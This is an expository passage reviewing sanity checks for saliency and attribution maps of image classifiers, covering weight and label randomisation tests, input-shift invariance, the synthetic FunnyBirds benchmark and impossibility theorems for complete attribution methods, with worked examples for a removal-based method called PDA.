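Deletion tests rank attribution methods differently partly because each test damages the photograph in a different way. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) leave the photograph unchanged and replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, which destroys its ability to classify. They then draw the attribution map again. If the new map looks like the old one, the old one cannot have shown what the network had learned.

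### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the layer nearest the output first, then the layer below it, and so on down to the input. After each step they compared the new map with the original. They used Inception v3 for ImageNet photographs and smaller networks for pictures of digits and clothes.

Randomising the network's layers changed the maps from gradient saliency and Grad-CAM, but not those from guided backpropagation, however many layers were randomised. The maps from guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, did not change either. This fits the earlier finding that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for "tiger cat" as for "boxer".

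With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. To see how both can happen, suppose four pixels have values of 0, 0, 0.9 and 1, the trained network's slopes are 2, −1, 3 and −2, and the scrambled network's slopes are −3, 2, −1 and 4. Gradient times input gives scores of 0, 0, 2.7 and −2 for the trained network and 0, 0, −0.9 and 4 for the scrambled one. The rank correlation between these two maps is −1 with the signs and 0.78 when the signs are ignored. Black pixels score zero whatever the slopes are, so two maps of the same digit will always look somewhat alike.

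In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. The maps from gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit, and integrated gradients still showed the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation. They also show that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures very similar to some attribution maps.

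*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test with eight methods. Scrambling the weights changed the maps from every method that leaves the gradients unmodified on the backward pass, and also those from DeepLIFT. The paper also suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map could change in this test simply by becoming noisier.

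### Why a good map can do badly on this test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that the weight test and deletion tests give opposite results. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP scored poorly in the weight test, which scrambles the network's weights. But they clearly beat gradient saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients in a test that covered regions with blurred content.

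Part of the explanation lies in how the weight test compares two maps. A common choice is the structural similarity index, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}.$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores within the same small window of maps A and B, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 0.05 and $C$ is 0.001, a covariance of 0.04 gives a factor of 0.80, while a covariance of 0 gives 0.01. Two maps of random noise have a covariance of about 0, so their similarity is close to 0, which is an almost perfect score on the test. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test cannot separate the effect of scrambling from the amount of noise in a map, and that researchers should not use it to rank methods. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain some of their success on the test.

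Scrambling only the upper layers also leaves the lower layers extracting the same features from the image. If a pixel does not affect those features, it cannot affect the output, so a faithful map must give it a score of zero both before and after scrambling. Binder and colleagues scrambled VGG-16 above its twelfth layer five times and drew LRP maps. Grass, skin and the surface of a lake had low scores every time, while the outline of a fish kept its high scores.

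Networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserve even more. In a ResNet-34, a 34-layer network of this kind, scrambling one late layer left the 1,000 logits strongly correlated with their original values, and the explanation stayed largely the same. An explanation that changed completely would have been wrong, since the network had changed little.

Guided backpropagation still fails the full version of the test, in which every layer is random. A map that stays the same under that change cannot describe what the network learned. The test is therefore useful for rejecting a method, but not for choosing between methods whose maps do change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise describes the weight and label tests as necessary but not sufficient.

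*Geometrically Guided Integrated Gradients* (2022) proposes a gentler version, which adds increasing amounts of noise to all the weights. As the noise grows, the class probability should fall towards chance and the map should gradually lose its resemblance to the original. This avoids the sharp boundary between intact and random layers. The paper applied the check to plain gradients, integrated gradients and its own method. All three passed, so the result doesn't show which methods the check would reject. A map of random noise would lose its resemblance at the first step, so it would fail only if the check also required the map to change gradually.

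### Removal maps when the network or the image changes

Adebayo and colleagues' results concern gradient-based methods. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) argues that black-box methods pass the tests in principle, because they use only the network's outputs. It reports that the inventors of RISE confirmed this for object-detection networks.

The argument is only partly sound, because a removal map must change when the outputs change, but it need not change everywhere. For a linear model with independent features, PDA's score is $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the weight times the pixel's distance from its usual value. Scrambling the weights changes $w_i$ but not $x_i - \mu_i$, just as it changes the gradient but not the input in gradient times input. With conditional sampling, a pixel of clear blue sky would still score close to zero in a scrambled network, because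 its replacement is almost the same blue. A PDA map could therefore keep part of its outline but lose its signs, so anyone running the test on PDA should compare the signed scores.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) covers the opposite case, where the network hardly changes. It shows that if two models' outputs never differ by more than some amount, their predictions with features removed never differ by more than that amount. This bound applies to the earlier example of a tiny ripple in the output, which can change a gradient greatly but a PDA difference only slightly. When the replacements come from the exact conditional distribution, the two models need to be this close only on realistic inputs.

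Lin and colleagues also bound the effect of slightly changing the image. Suppose moving an input by a distance $d$ changes the model's output by at most $Ld$, and the output never exceeds $B$ in size. A PDA difference with marginal sampling then changes by at most $2Ld$. With conditional sampling, the replacements depend on the image, and the limit becomes $(2L + 2BM)d$, where $M$ measures how fast their distribution shifts as the image changes. For two standardised pixels in a Gaussian model, $M$ is about 1.5 when their correlation is 0.9 and about 5 when it is 0.99. If $L = B = 1$, the limit is therefore about $5d$ or $12d$, compared with $2d$ under marginal sampling. These are worst cases, but they suggest that conditional maps may be less stable in photographs, where neighbouring pixels are highly correlated.

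### Shifting every pixel value

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, change the way a picture is written down as numbers, without changing the picture or what the network does with it. They trained a network on MNIST digits with black as 0 and white as 1. They then made a second network for digits with black as −1 and white as 0. The second network has the same weights but different biases in its first layer, which cancel the shift exactly. If $m$ is the shift, then

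$$f_2(x + m) = f_1(x)$$

for every image $x$. The networks give the same output and the same gradient for every digit, so one would expect identical maps.

Gradient saliency and guided backpropagation passed. Gradient times input failed because it multiplies the slope by the pixel value, which differs between the two networks' inputs. Where the slope is 2, a white pixel scores 2 in the first network and 0 in the second, while a black pixel scores 0 in the first and −2 in the second, so the nonzero scores move from the ink to the background. LRP also failed, and SmoothGrad passed or failed depending on the method it averaged.

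For integrated gradients, the result depended on the reference image. An image of zeros failed, because zero is black for one network and white for the other. A black image passed, because the value for black shifts with the input. Kindermans and colleagues then replaced the uniform shift with a checkerboard pattern added to every digit, and the black reference failed too. They could also choose a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map. But the reference in the checkerboard test was a plain image at the lowest pixel value. Adding the same pattern to the reference leaves the map unchanged, because the distance to the input and the gradients along the path stay the same.

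They did not include PDA, but the equation shows how it would behave. Suppose every replacement value $u$ for feature $i$ becomes $u + m_i$ in the second encoding. Each altered image is then the shifted version of an altered image from the first encoding, so the network gives the same output for it. The averages are equal, and so are the scores:

$$E_u\big[f_2(x_{\setminus i} + m_{\setminus i},\, u + m_i)\big] = E_u\big[f_1(x_{\setminus i},\, u)\big].$$

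This holds whether the shift is uniform, a checkerboard or an image of a cat. Patches taken from the same position in the shifted training images satisfy the condition. A Gaussian model with a separate mean for each position also satisfies it when refitted to the shifted data, because its covariances stay the same and the mean of the replacements moves by $m_i$.

Zintgraf and colleagues' Gaussian uses the same mean at every position in the photograph. It would handle a uniform shift but not one in the shape of a cat, because the mean would be an average of the cat and its surroundings. Occlusion with zeros can't handle even a uniform shift. A zero patch is black in the first network, so covering a blank area of a digit changes nothing, but it is white in the second, so the same patch adds ink.

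A method that fails this test has compared the image with a different reference in each encoding, so its answer is not necessarily wrong. But this is still a danger in practice, because zero stands for black in some image networks and for an average colour in others. Describing the reference by its appearance, such as "black" or "the average training image", avoids much of the ambiguity.

### Pictures with a planted answer

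None of the tests so far can confirm that a map highlights the right place. One can try to check this with images in which the right place is known. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) combined a digit and a geometric shape in one image and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted whichever object determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network.

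This complicates the verdict on guided backpropagation. In an ordinary photograph, the object that determines the label usually also has the most conspicuous edges, so a map that traces edges looks like a map that shows evidence. With two objects, the maps look different, and guided backpropagation did respond to what the network had learned. The paper concludes that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task, and it finds no reason on this basis to prefer plain gradients. It shows that a method can find the right object, but it doesn't test whether the scores within that object are correct.

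Other tests arrange photographs of several classes in a grid and check whether the map for "cat" stays inside the cat's tile. But a network that sees the whole grid may also use other tiles. Grass in another tile could raise its score for "cat", and a faithful map would then highlight the grass and do worse on the test. Such grids also differ from the single photographs that most classifiers learn from, as Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) point out in *FunnyBirds*.

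### Birds with removable parts

Hesse and colleagues, who later developed the single-patch test IDSDS, deal with both problems by using computer-generated images of birds. Each of the 50 invented species has a particular combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings on the same neutral body. A 3D program renders the bird with random background objects, lighting and viewpoint. To remove the beak, they render the scene again without it, which leaves no hole, seam or grey square. Half of the 50,000 training images have randomly chosen parts missing, so test images of incomplete birds resemble the training data. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

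Their test of correctness works like IDSDS, but uses the five parts of the bird instead of square patches. A test of class specificity uses two other species, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. The map for each species should give more weight to the parts that species shares with the bird. In both tests, a perfect score is 1 and an uninformative map would average 0.5.

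| Method | Correctness, VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | Class specificity, VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

RISE, the removal method tested, ranked the parts better than integrated gradients on two of the three networks, but integrated gradients was much better at distinguishing classes on all three. The architecture often mattered more than the family of methods. Grad-CAM's maps on the vision transformer were no more class-specific than chance, while a version of LRP designed for transformers scored 0.95. Taking absolute values of integrated gradients lowered its class specificity on every network, for example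 from 0.91 to 0.74 on the transformer. This makes sense because the negative scores help show which parts belong to another species.

LIME is the other removal method in the study. Hesse and colleagues used a version that only marks pixels as important or unimportant, so they could not run these two tests on it. On their third measure, which scores whether a map includes enough of the relevant parts without adding irrelevant ones, LIME scored 0.86 to 0.91, about the same as integrated gradients and well above RISE's 0.70 to 0.79. Hesse and colleagues attribute the weakness of coarse methods such as RISE partly to the small size of the birds' parts. They cite PDA but did not test it.

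Like IDSDS, the correctness test is circular for methods that remove one feature at a time, so a PDA map of the logit made with the same renderer would score 1. The test also shares PDA's difficulty with redundant evidence. The parts can be combined in 2,592 ways, but the dataset uses only 50. For a typical species, the chance that another species differs only in its tail is about one in seven, and the chance is lower for the other parts. Any four of the five parts therefore usually identify the bird, and a good classifier could give the same answer with any one part removed.

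This may be one reason why no method scored above 0.79 for correctness. Hesse and colleagues suggest that attribution maps either show relative importance poorly or oversimplify the network. They acknowledge that their standard treats the network as if it processed each part separately, which it may not do. BagNet, which does process small patches separately, had the highest average over all three measures.

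One component of the study relies on knowledge of the data rather than of the network. Hesse and colleagues know which sets of parts are sufficient to identify each species, and they reason that an accurate network must use at least one of these sets. But suppose the beak and tail are sufficient, and so are the wings and feet, and the network uses the wings and feet. A map that highlighted the beak and tail would still get full marks. The tests that remove parts and rerun the network are stronger evidence because they don't have this problem.

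The rendered birds are also much simpler than real photographs. Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic textures and backgrounds and found little effect on the results, since the networks learned to ignore them. The study therefore provides little evidence about networks that rely on the background, though maps are often most needed for such networks. The researchers recommend using their dataset alongside tests on natural images.

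### A theorem about scores that add up

Experiments can only test networks that someone has trained. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user could learn about any network from an attribution score. The user they consider wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes by a limited amount, for instance whether a higher income would raise the chance of a loan.

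The theorem covers methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means the scores add up to the output minus its average over the reference inputs. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties under mild conditions on the model, and so do Shapley values with marginal sampling.

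For example, a bank's model might use only income and give an applicant with an income of $50,000 a 0.7 probability of approval. The reference incomes are $30,000 and $70,000, equally common, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.3. By completeness, the score for income must be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, whether the probability is rising, falling or flat around $50,000. The gradient would distinguish these three cases because it would be positive, negative or zero, respectively.

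Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general under two assumptions.

1. Some of the reference values lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to behave in any chosen way inside that range and to continue in straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

For any two kinds of behaviour near the input, there are then two models that show them and get the same score. No rule for reading the score can tell them apart. If sensitivity is the share of "yes" cases that a rule detects and specificity the share of "no" cases that it correctly rejects, each taken for the least favourable model, then

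$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

A coin flip achieves exactly 1.

This result covers the worst case, and the networks people train might not be as bad. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study a simple family of functions, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a bell curve. Under their conditions, the score and the slope have different signs for between a quarter and a half of these functions.

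They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples per network, they varied single features by up to 10% of their range and tested whether each method could predict if an increase or a decrease would raise the output more, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to chance on images. The image test changed one pixel at a time, which may have too little effect on the output for any map to predict, so it is weaker evidence about whole regions.

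The theorem does not directly apply to single-feature PDA, which is not complete. But the models in the proof are sums of separate functions of each feature, and for such models PDA's difference score with marginal sampling is the feature's function minus its average. The two properties require the same score of the other methods, so PDA cannot distinguish the same pairs of models either. In the loan example, it gives 0.4, or about 2.4 bits as a weight of evidence, whether the curve is rising, falling or flat. Conditional sampling doesn't help as long as some replacements lie outside the range in question. The score still correctly describes what happens when the income becomes unknown.

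The result depends on how curved the model is. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that when a model is nearly linear, any method that is complete, linear (by a slightly stronger definition) and gives zero to unused features must agree closely with the gradient times the distance from the reference. They differ by at most $\tfrac12 L_x d M$, where $M$ is the model's largest curvature, $d$ is the number of features and $L_x$ measures how strongly the method reacts to changes in the model. With 150,528 colour values and $L_x = 1$, the curvature would have to be below about 0.000013 to keep this bound under 1. The bound is therefore useful for a small, smooth model but of little use for an image network.

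*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that when features are strongly correlated, models can predict equally well while relying on different features. No complete ranking can then be both faithful to each model and the same for all of them. This is a reason not to treat the ranking from one trained network as a property of the data, but it doesn't prevent a map from being faithful to that network.

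### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the practical question first and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a model responds to a feature within some range, one can try values throughout that range and see whether the output moves. They give a formula for the reliability of such a test. If a unit change in the feature changes the output by at most $L$, and the question is whether a change of up to $\delta$ in the feature can move the output by $\varepsilon$, then $n$ random trials detect a sensitive model with probability

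$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

The test never gives a false positive. For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it detects a sensitive model about 92% of the time with five trials.

The number of trials required grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting more than 90% of sensitive models takes roughly 20,000 trials. That is far fewer than a full PDA map requires, but it is enough to answer only one question about those ten pixels.

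PDA already runs the network on altered inputs, so some of the information lost in its score can be recovered without further runs. In the loan example, the score averages the outputs for different incomes. Plotting each output against its replacement income would show the shape of the curve, provided enough of those incomes fall within the range of interest.

The theorem matters most where people already draw such conclusions from a score. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. A value near zero can also result from effects that cancel in the average. Rerunning the analysis without the criterion would test the conclusion directly.

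### Maps and the people who read them

Bilodeau and colleagues replace the human reader with a fixed rule, such as "the output will rise if the score exceeds a threshold". Because their theorem covers every possible rule, a person who sees only the scores could not guarantee better results. In practice, people also use knowledge about incomes or X-rays that is not in the rule, and their predictions from a map may be better or worse than those made with a threshold.

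Experiments with human participants can measure this. Hesse and colleagues consider such experiments close to the real purpose of explanations, which is to help people understand a model, but point to their cost and to human biases. A participant's approval of a map measures only its plausibility. It is better to test whether participants who see the map predict the network's output, or spot its errors, more often than those who see only the image and the prediction.

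Computers can make some of the judgements that such studies ask of people. Hesse and colleagues examined ProtoPNet, a network that justifies its decision by matching patches of a new image with similar-looking patches from its training images. Of 1,000 patches in the new images, only 51% touched the same part of a bird as their supposed match, and 26.3% touched no part of a bird. An earlier study with human participants had also found that people often did not see ProtoPNet's matches as similar.
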